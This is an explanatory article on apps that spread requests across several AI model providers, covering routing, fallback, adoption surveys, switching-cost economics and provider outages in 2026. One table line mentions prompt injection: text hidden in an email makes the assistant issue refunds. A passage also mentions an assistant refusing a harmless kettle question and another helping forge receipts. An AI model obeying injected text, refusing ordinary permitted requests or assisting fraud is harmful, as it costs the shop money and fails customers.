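# Multi-homing across AI model providers: does using several models make an app safer?

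## How do apps use several AI models, and how many do?

Economists call using several competing suppliers or platforms at once multi-homing, and using only one single-homing. A driver who takes fares through two ride-hailing services is multi-homing. Many apps that run on large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now multi-home, sending some requests to one company's model and some to another's. Developers do this to get better answers, to pay less, or to keep the app running when one company's service stops. Each added model also has its own faults and limits on what it will do, and someone has to check them.

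### From the user to the model

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support assistant that a kettle arrived cracked, and asks for a refund. The assistant, which is the app in this example, adds the shop's instructions, the customer's order record and a list of actions the model may ask for, such as issuing a refund, then sends everything to the model as one request. The customer's words are often a small part of it. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* covers traffic from more than a thousand of the software-monitoring company's customers, and standing instructions made up 69% of the text sent to models.

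The request may next go to a gateway, which is software or a service that gives an app access to many models through one connection. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenRouter, the leading commercial gateway. OpenRouter relays every request and reply, and gives developers a single format for hundreds of models. It chooses among the companies that run a given model by price or speed, and lets developers name substitutes in advance. It charges a fee of about 5%.

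The gateway sends the request to a host, the company whose computers run the model. The host may be the provider, which develops the model and sells access to it, or another company. Anthropic develops Claude, for example, and the shop can reach Claude through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, tend to have more hosts. In late 2025 Demirer and colleagues counted 14 such models on OpenRouter with at least ten hosts each, while most closed models had only one. The model writes a reply, which travels back along the same chain. If the reply includes a request to issue the refund, the app pays the customer.

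An app that uses one model through two hosts still depends on a single model provider. A company that buys Claude through both Amazon and Google has some protection against a fault in Amazon's data centres but none against a flaw in Claude. The model can also differ slightly between hosts. Demirer and colleagues note that hosts can reduce the amount of text a model can take in or run it at lower numerical precision.

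### Five ways to use a pool of models

An app's model pool is the set of models it can send requests to. Developers use the pool in five main ways, and one app often combines several of them.

The simplest way to use several models is to assign a fixed model to each task. The shop might have a small, cheap model sort incoming messages and a larger one write the replies. This lets the developer match each model's price and capability to its task. The developer also knows in advance which model will handle each task, so there are fewer combinations to test.

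A router uses a rule or a classifier to choose a model for each request based on the message. For example, it might send a question about delivery times to a cheap model and a threat of legal action to a stronger one. Apps use routers mostly to save money. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) cites a router called RouteLLM, which was trained on data about which answers people prefer and cut costs by 85% on one standard test and 45% on another. This kind of router has to estimate how hard a request is before any model has tried it.

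In a cascade the app does not have to guess. It tries the cheap model first, checks the result, and passes the request to a stronger model if the result falls short. Costa works through an example with July 2026 list prices and made-up but plausible success rates. GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.132 per attempt at a support ticket and resolves 45% of tickets. Claude Sonnet 5 costs $0.24 and resolves 75%. Dividing cost by success rate gives the price of a resolved ticket, about $0.29 for Luna and $0.32 for Sonnet. Now send every ticket to Luna and only the failures to Sonnet:

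- average cost: 0.132 + 0.55 × 0.24 = $0.264 per ticket
- success rate: 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.75 = 86%
- cost per resolved ticket: 0.264 ÷ 0.86 = about $0.31

The cascade resolves 86% of tickets, more than Sonnet alone and at a slightly lower cost per resolved ticket, only if Sonnet resolves 75% of the tickets that Luna fails to resolve. Those are likely to be the hard ones. If Sonnet can instead resolve every ticket Luna can, plus some others, the cascade resolves 75% of tickets, the same as Sonnet alone, and each resolved ticket costs about $0.35, which is more than with Sonnet alone. Any saving therefore depends on how often the two models fail on the same tickets. The calculation also assumes that the app can tell, at no cost, when Luna has failed.

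Fallback means sending a request to another model after the first fails or declines. Its main purpose is to keep replies coming when the host returns an error or takes too long. Unlike the rest of the pool, a fallback model may get almost no real traffic until the main model stops working, so its mistakes can go unnoticed until then.

Finally, the app can send the same request to several models and compare the answers, by a vote or by asking another model to judge. Apps do this to catch mistakes, but it is expensive because the app pays for every answer. It also sends the customer's details to every provider or host involved.

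### Four things that "safety" can mean

When a developer calls an app safer, the failure in view may be any of four.

| Failure | In the shop's case | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | The host is overloaded and the customer sees an error message | Share of requests that get a usable reply |
| Wrong answer | The assistant promises a 90-day return period when the shop allows 30 | Error rate, and how often two models err on the same questions |
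| Harmful compliance | A user asks for help in forging receipts, and the assistant obliges | Harmful-compliance rate: the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out |
| Compromise by an attacker | Someone who controls the gateway reads customers' addresses, or text hidden in an email makes the assistant issue refunds | Attack surface: all the points at which an attacker can influence the system or take data from it |

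One change can reduce the first of these failures and increase the last. For example, adding a second provider through a new gateway may keep the assistant running during an outage, but the gateway also gives attackers another place to read the traffic. A fallback also doesn't correct wrong answers that arrive on time.

A model, or a filter around it, may refuse a request on safety or policy grounds, and the refusal can be either a failure or the correct response. The app has failed if its assistant won't discuss a kettle because the customer mentioned a burn, but it has worked as it should if the assistant declines to help forge a receipt. A fallback rule that treats all refusals alike will try the next model in both cases.

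### How common multi-homing is

The most quoted figure is that 81% of large companies use three or more families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier. It comes from a survey reported in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, January 2026), published for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). An outside firm questioned 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, each with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The firm did not pick them at random, and Wang and colleagues warn that the group may lean towards companies that are ahead in AI. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about plus or minus eight percentage points.

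The 81% also includes models "in testing or production". Among the same companies, 44% had Anthropic's models in production, but over 63% had them in production or testing, so the share with three families in live use is probably well below 81%. Costa writes in the abstract that 81% of Global 2000 enterprises run three or more, but the figure includes models in testing and comes from 100 selected companies, not the whole list.

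The publisher, a16z, also has interests here. It discloses that it invests in OpenAI, and its staff have worked closely with OpenRouter, which sells access to many models. Employees of both firms wrote *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of usage on OpenRouter. The tie to OpenRouter might be a reason to suspect that the 81% is inflated. The investment in OpenAI is not, because an OpenAI investor has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many customers also buy from OpenAI's rivals. An earlier a16z survey, from 2025, found that 37% of respondents used five or more models, up from 29%. Respondents bought from several vendors mainly because models differ by use case, and less to avoid depending on one vendor.

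Traffic records don't rely on executives' memories, but each set covers only one company's customers. More than 70% of the organisations in Datadog's data use three or more models; *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures* (Knowles, 2026) gives the share as 69%. The share using more than six nearly doubled in a year. But Datadog counts models, not providers, so a company that runs both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 counts as using two models even though it has one provider. Older models often stay in use. In March 2026, 22% of the organisations still used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 19% still used Sonnet 4.5.

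Newer figures from the autumn of 2026 show the same pattern and have the same weakness. The network and security company F5 found that organisations use seven models on average and that 52% chain or coordinate several, according to International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026). In November, the data company Databricks reported a growing range of providers and growing use of open-weight models among more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). All of those organisations already use Databricks' gateway, which makes them more likely than most to mix providers.

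The best evidence on how much these companies use their second model is older and less impressive. Demirer and colleagues examined monthly records of firms that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. Most of those multi-model firms put more than 90% of their usage through a single model, and the researchers conclude that most were experimenting. A substantial minority put at least 15% of their usage through a second model.

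The Azure records can overstate or understate multi-homing. Nearly all the heavily used models on Azure in those years came from OpenAI, so a firm that used two models there usually got both from one provider. But a firm that bought GPT-4o from Azure and Claude directly from Anthropic would look like a single-homer. The same team also collected OpenRouter's public pages, which list the 20 heaviest users of each model and what else those users run. These data cover every major provider and show people who use the same coding app choosing different models at the same time. However, they overrepresent young companies and leave out requests that apps send directly to a provider.

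A company with a contract for a second model also may not be able to switch to it quickly. Gateway providers promise that switching takes a change to one line of code. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. About 47% said their company had replaced the model inside a working application in the past year. Of these, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it required little more than changing settings. A firm that sends 95% of its traffic to one model and has never tuned its app for another has, at most, a partial backup.

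Large companies differ on whether to use more than one provider. According to Costa, JPMorgan designed its internal AI portal, which serves over 200,000 employees, to switch between outside models. Morgan Stanley chose a close partnership with OpenAI alone, which avoided the separate security review and contract that each additional provider requires.

### Harvey: from one provider to three

Harvey, which makes AI software for law firms, has published its reasons for multi-homing as they developed. OpenAI backed Harvey financially, and Harvey used only OpenAI's models, according to Digital Watch's *Harvey adds Google and Anthropic AI*. In May 2025 Harvey (2025) announced that it would add models from Anthropic and Google, hosted on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

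The argument at the time was quality. On BigLaw Bench, Harvey's own set of legal tasks, seven models beat the system Harvey had first tested less than a year before, and three of them came from companies other than OpenAI. Strengths also varied by task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro excelled at drafting but struggled with trial preparation, because it reasoned poorly about rules of evidence such as hearsay. Small gaps compound in work with several steps. If each of three steps gets 80% of the way, only about half of the job gets done (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Harvey therefore planned to choose a model for each step of a complex task. For ordinary use, a router picks the model, but lawyers can instead choose one from a menu. Anthropic's customer story *Harvey transforms legal work with Claude* reports that Harvey had Claude running across its platform in under a month. That is roughly the "few weeks"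 given by Marshall's respondents, and Harvey already had a test suite when it began.

By March 2026, Harvey was citing reliability as well as quality as a reason to use several models. Grupen (2026) wrote in *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* that Harvey can move work to another model when a provider runs short of capacity or goes down, but did not say how often this has happened or how well it went. Harvey also lets a law firm's administrators switch off any provider they object to. This limits the protection against outages, since a firm that has switched off two of the three providers has no other provider to fall back on.

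Three months later, the emphasis had moved again, to conflicts of interest and cost. Pereyra (2026) explained in *Why we Built our own Cloud Agent Infrastructure* that a client that builds its own AI models will not let its lawyers send confidential matters through a competitor's models, so a firm with many technology clients needs several providers regardless of which models are best. Harvey was also sending simpler tasks to cheaper models, including open-weight ones that it hosts itself, and reported costs three to five times lower than with top models alone. Routing was the hard part because providers differ in how their models call tools, when they stop and how they fail, and a task that engineers have tuned for one model does worse on another. Harvey had to write its own software layer to handle those differences before the choice of model could become, in Pereyra's words, "just a routing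 decision".

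## What does platform economics predict when apps use several providers?

Harvey's software layer lowered its switching cost, which is the money, work or risk involved in moving from one supplier to another. Economic theory predicts that a buyer who can leave easily gets better prices and service, even if it never leaves. Research on switching costs applies to the relationship between an app and a model provider, while research on platforms that connect two groups, such as card networks, applies to gateways.

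### Markets with two sides

In *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003), the economists Rochet and Tirole took the word "multihome" from internet terminology and applied it to markets like payment cards. A card is useful to shoppers only if shops accept it, and to shops only if shoppers carry it. Each side gains when the other grows, which economists call a cross-side network effect. Game consoles work the same way, since players want a console with many games and developers want to make games for a console with many players.

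A platform like this has to decide both how much to charge in total and how to split the charge between the two sides. In Rochet and Tirole's model, the volume of business is the share of buyers willing to take part at their price, multiplied by the share of sellers willing to take part at theirs. For example, a gateway that connects apps with hosts might have to collect 10 cents on each batch of requests. If it charges each side 5 cents, and half the apps and three-quarters of the hosts take part, it carries 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the possible traffic. If it charges hosts all 10 cents and apps nothing, and all the apps but only half the hosts take part, traffic rises to 50%, a third more, and the gateway still collects 10 cents a batch. Similarly, console makers treat players as a loss leader and earn their money from game developers.

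How a platform splits its fee between the two sides matters only if neither side can pass its share on to the other. Card networks have often barred shops from charging extra for card payments, so shops could not pass the fee on specifically to the customers who paid by card. Hosts may have more freedom to pass on a gateway's fee. If a host can raise its price on one gateway by exactly what that gateway charges it, the app ends up paying the fee, and the gateway is more like an ordinary reseller that adds a markup.

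Multi-homing on one side of a platform affects prices on the other. In Rochet and Tirole's example, when Visa cuts the fee it charges shops, they are more tempted to refuse the costlier American Express card, but only if many American Express customers also carry a Visa. In a 2003 model of platforms as matchmakers, Bernard Caillaud and Bruno Jullien found more generally that platforms compete harder when they can't stop users from multi-homing.

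Armstrong (2005), in *Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, studied what happens when one side of a market joins every platform (multi-homes) and the other side joins just one (single-homes). Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. Each platform is the only route to its single-homing users, so it can charge the multi-homing side a monopoly price for access to them. Platforms still compete for the single-homing users, so they pass much of the profit on to them through low prices or free service.

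Belleflamme and Peitz (2017), in *Platform Competition*, show that the side that multi-homes can gain from it. They compared Armstrong's bottleneck with a market in which both sides single-home. When sellers become able to multi-home, prices on the two sides move in opposite directions, and the sellers' price may be the one that falls. A platform with multi-homing sellers has to persuade each seller that joining is worth the fee, not that its offer is better than its rival's, and sellers may be more sensitive to price when deciding whether to join than when choosing between platforms. In some cases buyers, sellers and platforms all gain. They also found that whenever platforms profit from making sellers deal with them exclusively, buyers are worse off.

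### The gateway as the platform

A provider that sells access to a model is not a platform in this sense. The shop from the earlier example pays Anthropic for replies, and it doesn't matter to the shop whether a second group has joined Anthropic. A gateway does have two sides, because app developers want a wide choice of models and hosts want many apps.

Hosts can sell through several gateways. An app has less reason to use more than one, since a second gateway means another contract, another set of credentials and another place to keep records. An app can therefore multi-home across six models and still single-home on its gateway. If most apps do this, the bottleneck theory suggests that gateways will charge apps low fees to attract them and try to earn their money from hosts. Their power over hosts is limited because large providers also sell directly to apps, so an app that dislikes its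 gateway can bypass it.

In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, which by then offered more than 400 models from over 80 providers, for $8 billion. Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion a few months earlier, according to Semafor's *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026). Semafor's explanation is that Stripe can afford to let routing become a low-margin business because it can earn money on related services, such as billing, tax and fraud checks.

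That would be a loss leader like the game console, except that one product would subsidize another sold to the same app, rather than one side of a market subsidizing the other. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of research on switching costs, describes this better. It uses the term "shopping costs" for the extra trouble of dealing with each additional supplier, which gives companies a reason to sell several products. An app that already takes payments through Stripe could avoid dealing with another supplier by routing its requests there too. Cheap routing could therefore make the gateway harder to leave, because the app would lose that convenience.

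When the companies announced the deal, OpenRouter's chief executive, Alex Atallah, said developers need "a neutral layer" to manage their models. Stripe's main business is payments, so it has less reason to favour one provider's models than a provider-owned gateway would. But any gateway that chooses a model or host for the app could earn more on some routes than on others. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) analyses a similar problem in AI assistants that pass requests to outside tools. The company behind the assistant has more reason to favour its own tools when they are more profitable, when users are inattentive, and when outsiders find it hard to check where requests went. An app can protect itself by naming the models and hosts it wants, but it gives up some of the convenience it is paying the gateway for.

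### What it costs to leave a provider

Switching costs matter more than network effects in the app's dealings with the provider. Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model has two identical suppliers, one customer and two periods, and the suppliers can't make binding promises about future prices.

Suppose any provider would spend $100,000 a year to serve the shop's assistant, and the shop would have to spend $30,000 to change provider. In the second year, the shop's current provider can charge just under $130,000, because moving to a rival that charged only its costs would cost the shop $130,000 in total. Both providers expect this in the first year, so they compete for the shop until the first-year price falls to $70,000. The shop pays $200,000 over the two years, the same as it would have paid with no switching cost.

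Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing and warn that the early bargain often doesn't make up for the later high price. Suppliers may spend their expected profits on marketing instead of discounts. Very low introductory prices can attract customers who leave as soon as the offer ends. Customers may also buy too much while the price is low and too little once it is high. Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them.

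Real models also differ in quality, so the example needs one more term. Say the shop uses provider A and could move to provider B. It stays with A as long as A's price is no higher than B's price, plus the switching cost, plus the extra value the shop gets from A's better model. The lowest price B can offer without losing money is its cost. The most A can charge is therefore:

A's highest price = B's cost + switching cost + A's quality advantage

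If the two providers have the same costs, A's markup can't exceed the switching cost plus the quality advantage. The table uses an assumed cost of $100,000 a year for each provider to serve the shop.

| Shop's position | Switching cost | A's quality advantage | Most A can charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | $40,000 | $15,000 | $155,000 |
| B already connected and tested | $5,000 | $15,000 | $120,000 |
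| B connected, and B's model is now better | $5,000 | −$10,000 | $95,000 |

With B ready to use, the shop can pay up to $35,000 a year less to A without sending B any customer messages. In the last row, A can't cover its costs and loses the shop. Keeping B ready also costs money, because the shop has to test and tune its assistant for both models and repeat that work when either one changes. If this costs $20,000 a year, the price cut alone makes a ready backup worth having. If it costs $50,000, the shop needs another reason, such as protection from outages. Signing a contract with B without testing its model does little to improve the shop's bargaining position, because the shop would still have to do the $40,000 of work.

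The example assumes that B is willing to sell at cost. Farrell and Klemperer describe research in which some customers find it harder to switch than others. With only two suppliers, a customer who leaves one must go to the other, which can make a profit on the newcomer. With three or more similar suppliers, at least two compete for anyone willing to switch, and that competition eliminates the profit. A third provider can therefore save the shop money even if the shop never uses it.

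Providers also usually post one price for everybody, so A can't charge each app the most it would pay. It has to compromise between a high price for customers who are stuck and a low one that attracts new customers. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, collected 27 weeks of posted prices and usage for 53 models, ending in February 2026. Most models kept their launch price throughout, and price changes within a model accounted for only about 0.02% of the variation in prices. Providers on OpenRouter were therefore not attracting apps to a model with a low list price and then raising that price. They could still have charged more for a successor model or offered large customers smaller private discounts, neither of which would change a model's posted price.

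OpenRouter also shows how much the quality term matters, because changing models there takes little technical work. Lisk estimated that when one product's price rises by 10%, demand for another product of the same type, open-weight or proprietary, rises by about 1.3%, while demand for a product of the other type rises by less than 0.1%. An open-weight model may therefore put little pressure on the price of a proprietary one, even when an app could switch between them in minutes. Lisk had to group models by provider and tier because individual prices moved so little, and also had to assume the size of the whole market. The gap between the same-type and other-type estimates stayed about the same when that assumed size changed.

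Lisk's estimate of how users react to a product's own price is less reliable because it depends on the assumed market size. In the main version, a 10% price rise cuts usage by about 8%, so a provider could raise its revenue by charging more. That would fit Farrell and Klemperer's account of companies that keep prices low at first to build a customer base. But with a smaller assumed market, usage falls by about 11%, and the price rise no longer increases revenue.

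### Models as inputs

An app buys a model as an input, just as a manufacturer buys a component. Manufacturers often second-source components, meaning they arrange for two companies to supply the same part. If one supplier raises its price or misses a delivery, the other can fill the order.

AI models fit this picture only in part. Two hosts for Claude supply nearly the same product, but both depend on Anthropic. Adding a second provider removes that dependence, but its model isn't interchangeable with the first, so tasks tuned for the first model may do worse on it, as Harvey found. Open-weight models with many hosts come closest to a true second source, since the developer can't take back the copies that hosts already have.

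Second sources can also protect buyers from poor service. Farrell and Klemperer point out that a supplier can exploit locked-in customers with low quality as easily as with high prices. A contract that fixes the price is little help if it can't also specify future quality. Even the supplier may want its customers to have a second source, because an app developer who fears that service will get worse may not build on its model at all. The developer is likely to worry less if other companies can run the same model. Companies that release their models' files give up control over who sells the models, but they offer customers this reassurance.

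Large buyers sometimes create a second source. Farrell and Klemperer describe buyers who switch suppliers to strengthen their bargaining position, and others who commit to ignoring switching costs in future purchases so that the current supplier has to offer a better price. Switching is wasted effort if it only moves money from the supplier to the buyer. But where suppliers charge everyone the same price, it can lower that price for other customers too. In a market with posted prices, apps that multi-home may therefore save money for apps that don't.

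### When the provider competes with the app

Anthropic sells Claude to companies that make coding tools, and it also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. A provider in this position could give its rivals slower replies, tighter usage limits or fewer features than its own product gets. Economists call it vertical foreclosure when a company uses its control of an input to weaken its competitors in the market for the finished product.

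Besanson models when a provider would profit from giving worse service to a rival that builds on its model. The provider gains if users leave the rival's tool for its own, and it loses if the rival buys less access to the model. Suppose that worse service for one rival would bring the provider's own tool 1,000 more users, each worth $10 a month in profit, for a total gain of $10,000 a month. The rival spends $200,000 a month on the provider's models. If it moves 3% of that spending elsewhere, the provider loses $6,000 a month in revenue and comes out ahead. If it moves 10%, the provider loses $20,000 a month and would have done better to treat the rival fairly.

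A gateway makes it easier for the rival to move that 10%. Besanson therefore expects gateways and multi-homing to weaken a provider's motive for foreclosure, but least where developers have built an app around one model's special features or their own custom training. A provider may also treat app makers well while they are choosing a model, then let the service get worse once they depend on it. In Besanson's model, it can do this until the app maker would be just as well off leaving, so the switching cost limits the decline in service as it limited the price in the shop's case. An app maker that would have to spend $40,000 to move will put up with service worth up to $40,000 less than it could get elsewhere.

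The model has only one provider, so it can't show how several providers would react to one another. It uses a single number to represent everything a rival might do in response to bad service, from closing down to moving some of its traffic. Besanson also gives figures for the gap between the service companies give their own apps and the service they give rivals, such as 0.27 for Google on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures don't follow from the paper's formula. With the values Besanson lists for Google, including 20 equal rivals, the formula can't produce a gap above about 0.08 at any market share. The general result, that providers have less to gain from foreclosure when customers can leave easily, doesn't depend on these figures. Besanson calls the company figures illustrative and, as of April 2026, knew of no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code over rival tools.

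Multi-homing also helps little when a provider keeps its best model off the market. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to about a dozen partners. A security app outside that group could get an equally good model only if another provider sold one. Besanson accepts that such limits can benefit society when a model is dangerous, and proposes that providers publish their reasons and the conditions for wider release.

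### Hidden quality and harm to other people

The shop's calculation assumes the shop knows how good each model is. Besanson's model similarly assumes that app makers see the quality of service before they decide whether to buy. In practice they may not be able to judge it. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson lists several innocent explanations, including a shortage of capacity and changes in what developers were asking the model to do. Telling the possible causes apart would take months of repeated tests that send identical requests through different channels.

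Safety can be harder to judge than speed. The shop will notice slow replies within a day, but a model that is slightly more likely to help forge a receipt may handle ordinary customers just as well as before. If the shop can't see that difference, it won't consider it when comparing A with B. A provider then has more to gain by competing on price and speed, which its customers can see.

The shop also counts only its own gains and losses. Suppose B's service costs $10,000 a year less than A's and seems just as good, but B's mistakes leak customers' addresses and cost them $15,000. Lawsuits or a damaged reputation might make the shop pay for some of this. If they don't, and the move costs only $5,000 because B is already connected, the shop saves $5,000 in the first year by switching, while its customers lose $15,000. If the move had cost $40,000, the shop would probably have stayed with A.

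## Does a second provider protect an app from outages and withdrawn models?

The shop in the earlier example can get a lower price from provider A without ever sending provider B a message, but during an outage B has to handle the shop's requests. How much downtime this prevents depends on how often A and B fail at the same time and how reliably the app switches to B. Providers also sometimes withdraw a working model, and then the app may have to rely on B for weeks instead of hours.

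### How much downtime a backup removes

Suppose A and B are each down 0.5% of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so an app that uses only A loses 0.005 × 8,760 = 43.8 hours a year. An app that falls back to B stops only when both are down. If the failures are independent, meaning an outage at A doesn't make one at B more likely, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, or about 13 minutes a year. A third provider that is just as reliable and also fails independently would reduce this to about four seconds.

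Real providers are not that independent, because some rent computers from the same companies and send traffic through the same networks. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several supposedly separate components. A standard way to allow for this, the beta-factor model, splits each component's downtime into a part of its own and a part that hits all the components at once. Suppose a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from shared events:

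- shared events: 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005, or 4.4 hours a year
- separate failures that happen to overlap: (0.9 × 0.005)² ≈ 0.00002, or 11 minutes a year
- total: about 4.6 hours a year

The app now loses about 20 times as much time as it would if failures were independent, but still only about a tenth of what it would lose with A alone. If the shared events also hit a third provider, adding it hardly helps, because it can remove only the 11 minutes.

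An app that reaches both providers through one gateway stops working whenever the gateway does. A gateway that is down 0.1% of the time stops the app for almost 9 hours a year, which is longer than the time both providers are down at once. The app can avoid some of that downtime by keeping a direct connection to one provider to use when the gateway fails.

All these figures assume that the app successfully switches to B every time. If one switch in five fails, the app stays down for a fifth of the time B could have covered, which adds nearly 8 hours of downtime.

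| Setup | Hours down per year |
|---|---|
| A alone | 43.8 |
| A and B, independent failures | 0.2 |
| A and B, a tenth of downtime shared | 4.6 |
| The same, through a gateway down 0.1% of the time | 13.3 |
| The same, and one changeover in five fails | 21 |

Even the worst of these two-provider setups halves the downtime. But the inputs are invented, and a buyer can't look up how much of the downtime would hit both providers at once.

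### What causes outages

OpenAI publishes explanations of many of its incidents, and seven from March to July 2026 show some of the problems a backup has to handle. Four began with OpenAI's own changes. On 4 March an internal scheduler ran a large batch of queued tasks at once, which left less capacity for the models, according to OpenAI (2026). On 2 June a new configuration made one service connect to another repeatedly until it used up capacity shared by several products, OpenAI found. On 14 July a routing change sent ChatGPT's web traffic to too few of OpenAI's servers. On 25 July engineers installed a configuration that was incompatible with a service already running. After they removed it, an automatic system put it back.

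The other three began with maintenance on infrastructure that OpenAI depends on. Cloud maintenance cut capacity in one region on 19 July, and an infrastructure company's unintended maintenance disrupted the login database on 21 July. The longest incident came on 23 July, when an infrastructure company's maintenance system mistakenly included network devices in routine work, and traffic into and out of one region failed. After service first recovered, the same company's automatic defences against floods of junk traffic began dropping OpenAI's traffic. OpenAI took nearly seven hours to restore everything.

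These three incidents account for about 8 of the 13 hours that the seven lasted, mostly because of the one on 23 July. They could also become common-cause failures. A bad configuration inside OpenAI doesn't affect Anthropic's servers, but if another provider was running its models in the same region on 23 July, its customers may have seen errors too. So may an app whose own servers were there. A second provider therefore protects an app well against OpenAI's own mistakes, but protects it against mistakes by OpenAI's suppliers only if the second provider uses different ones.

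Much of this downtime didn't affect apps, because only two of the five July incidents, on 23 and 25 July, disrupted the API, through which apps send requests. Together those two lasted 8 hours and 7 minutes, or 1.1% of the month, about twice the 0.5% in the example. Counting all of that time as downtime overstates the loss, because only some users saw errors, but the count also leaves out any July incidents beyond these five.

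Claude has had long disruptions too. A network fault inside Anthropic's infrastructure raised error rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 overnight on 26–27 March. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) lists the incident as lasting 9 hours and 46 minutes, but error rates returned to normal almost three hours before Anthropic declared the incident over.

### Why a changeover can fail

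The same incidents show how a sensible-looking fallback rule can fail. On 2 June, many API requests were slow to start producing a reply. An app that changes provider only when it receives an error message would have kept its customers waiting, so it also needs a time limit. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, returned the wrong error code, one that normally means a customer has sent too many requests. Software often responds to that code by waiting and trying again, which would have been a mistake that evening.

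Retrying the same provider is often worthwhile when only some requests are failing. If one request in five fails at random, three attempts in a row all fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But when a service is overloaded, failures aren't independent, and each retry adds to the load.

Going back to A too soon is another risk. On 25 July, OpenAI's first disruption ended at 2:50 a.m. Pacific time and the second began at 4:24. An app that returned all its traffic to OpenAI as soon as the first ended would have been interrupted twice. It is safer to send A a small share of requests first and increase it gradually, though an app that finished doing this within the hour and a half between the disruptions would still have been fully exposed to the second.

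The backup also needs access to everything the main model was using. The 23 July incident affected OpenAI's file search, which lets a model search documents a customer has stored with OpenAI. If the shop keeps its only searchable copy of the returns policy there, B's model can answer customers but can't check the policy. During the 21 July incident, some people couldn't log in to the API platform, although requests from apps that were already connected still worked. If a team hasn't set up its account with a backup provider before it needs to switch, a similar login problem there could prevent it from switching.

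An app that switches providers mid-conversation can repeat an action it has already taken. Suppose A's model requests a $40 refund, the app pays it, and A fails before the model can confirm this to the customer. The app then passes the conversation to B's model, which requests the refund again because the conversation still shows an unresolved complaint. To avoid paying twice, the app has to record each refund itself and reject a second request for the same order. An availability figure would include both the double refund and a wrong answer from B as successes, since the customer got a reply in each case.

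Teams can find many of these faults by switching off their main model. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, suggests a test in which employees must finish the same task through the fallback without asking for new access, rewriting prompts or waiting for engineers. Sending a small part of everyday traffic to B also helps find such faults.

### The outage of 3 September 2026

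On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had outages at the same time. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to go down together. Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google recorded no incident.

| Service | Trouble (Pacific time) | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
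| Claude | 6:23 to 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 to 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | From 7:43 a.m.; main fault fixed about 8:17, incident closed 9:55 | A routing error |

Ticong compared the companies' incident records and found that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, which matches the time from the start of OpenAI's fault to Claude's recovery. If two providers were each down 0.5% of the time and failed independently, they would take about seven years to accumulate that much joint downtime.

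All three providers were probably completely down together for less than the full 93 minutes. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the routing error began around 7:43 and that engineers had put a fix in place by about 8:17, about 34 minutes later. But Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports a later period of raised error rates at OpenAI, and the company's log, copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), stayed open until 9:55.

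An app with a backup may have fared better than people using the chatbots. Switching between Claude's API and Grok's American APIs would have helped little, because both had problems. But OpenAI listed ChatGPT and Codex as affected that day, not its API, which it does name in reports on other incidents. An app that switched from Claude to OpenAI's API might have kept running all morning.

For much of the morning, an app running on Opus 5 could have used Anthropic's cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 as its backup, without a second provider. Anthropic's log, copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), includes a list of affected models that the company called exhaustive. The list has several versions of Opus, Fable and Mythos, but not Sonnet 5. By 8:25 only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were still failing. According to WIRED, Sonnet 5 had only a brief problem shortly after 9 a.m.

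#### Did the outages share a cause?

No one has established a common cause. When several companies in one industry fail together, people usually suspect a shared supplier, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their clouds that day. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were running normally (*Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*).

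A link between Claude and Grok is more plausible. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, and the two services' problems began within minutes of each other. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" for the Memphis outage, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). But SpaceXAI didn't name the partners. Anthropic also runs Claude on computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it hasn't said whether its infrastructure issue was in Memphis.

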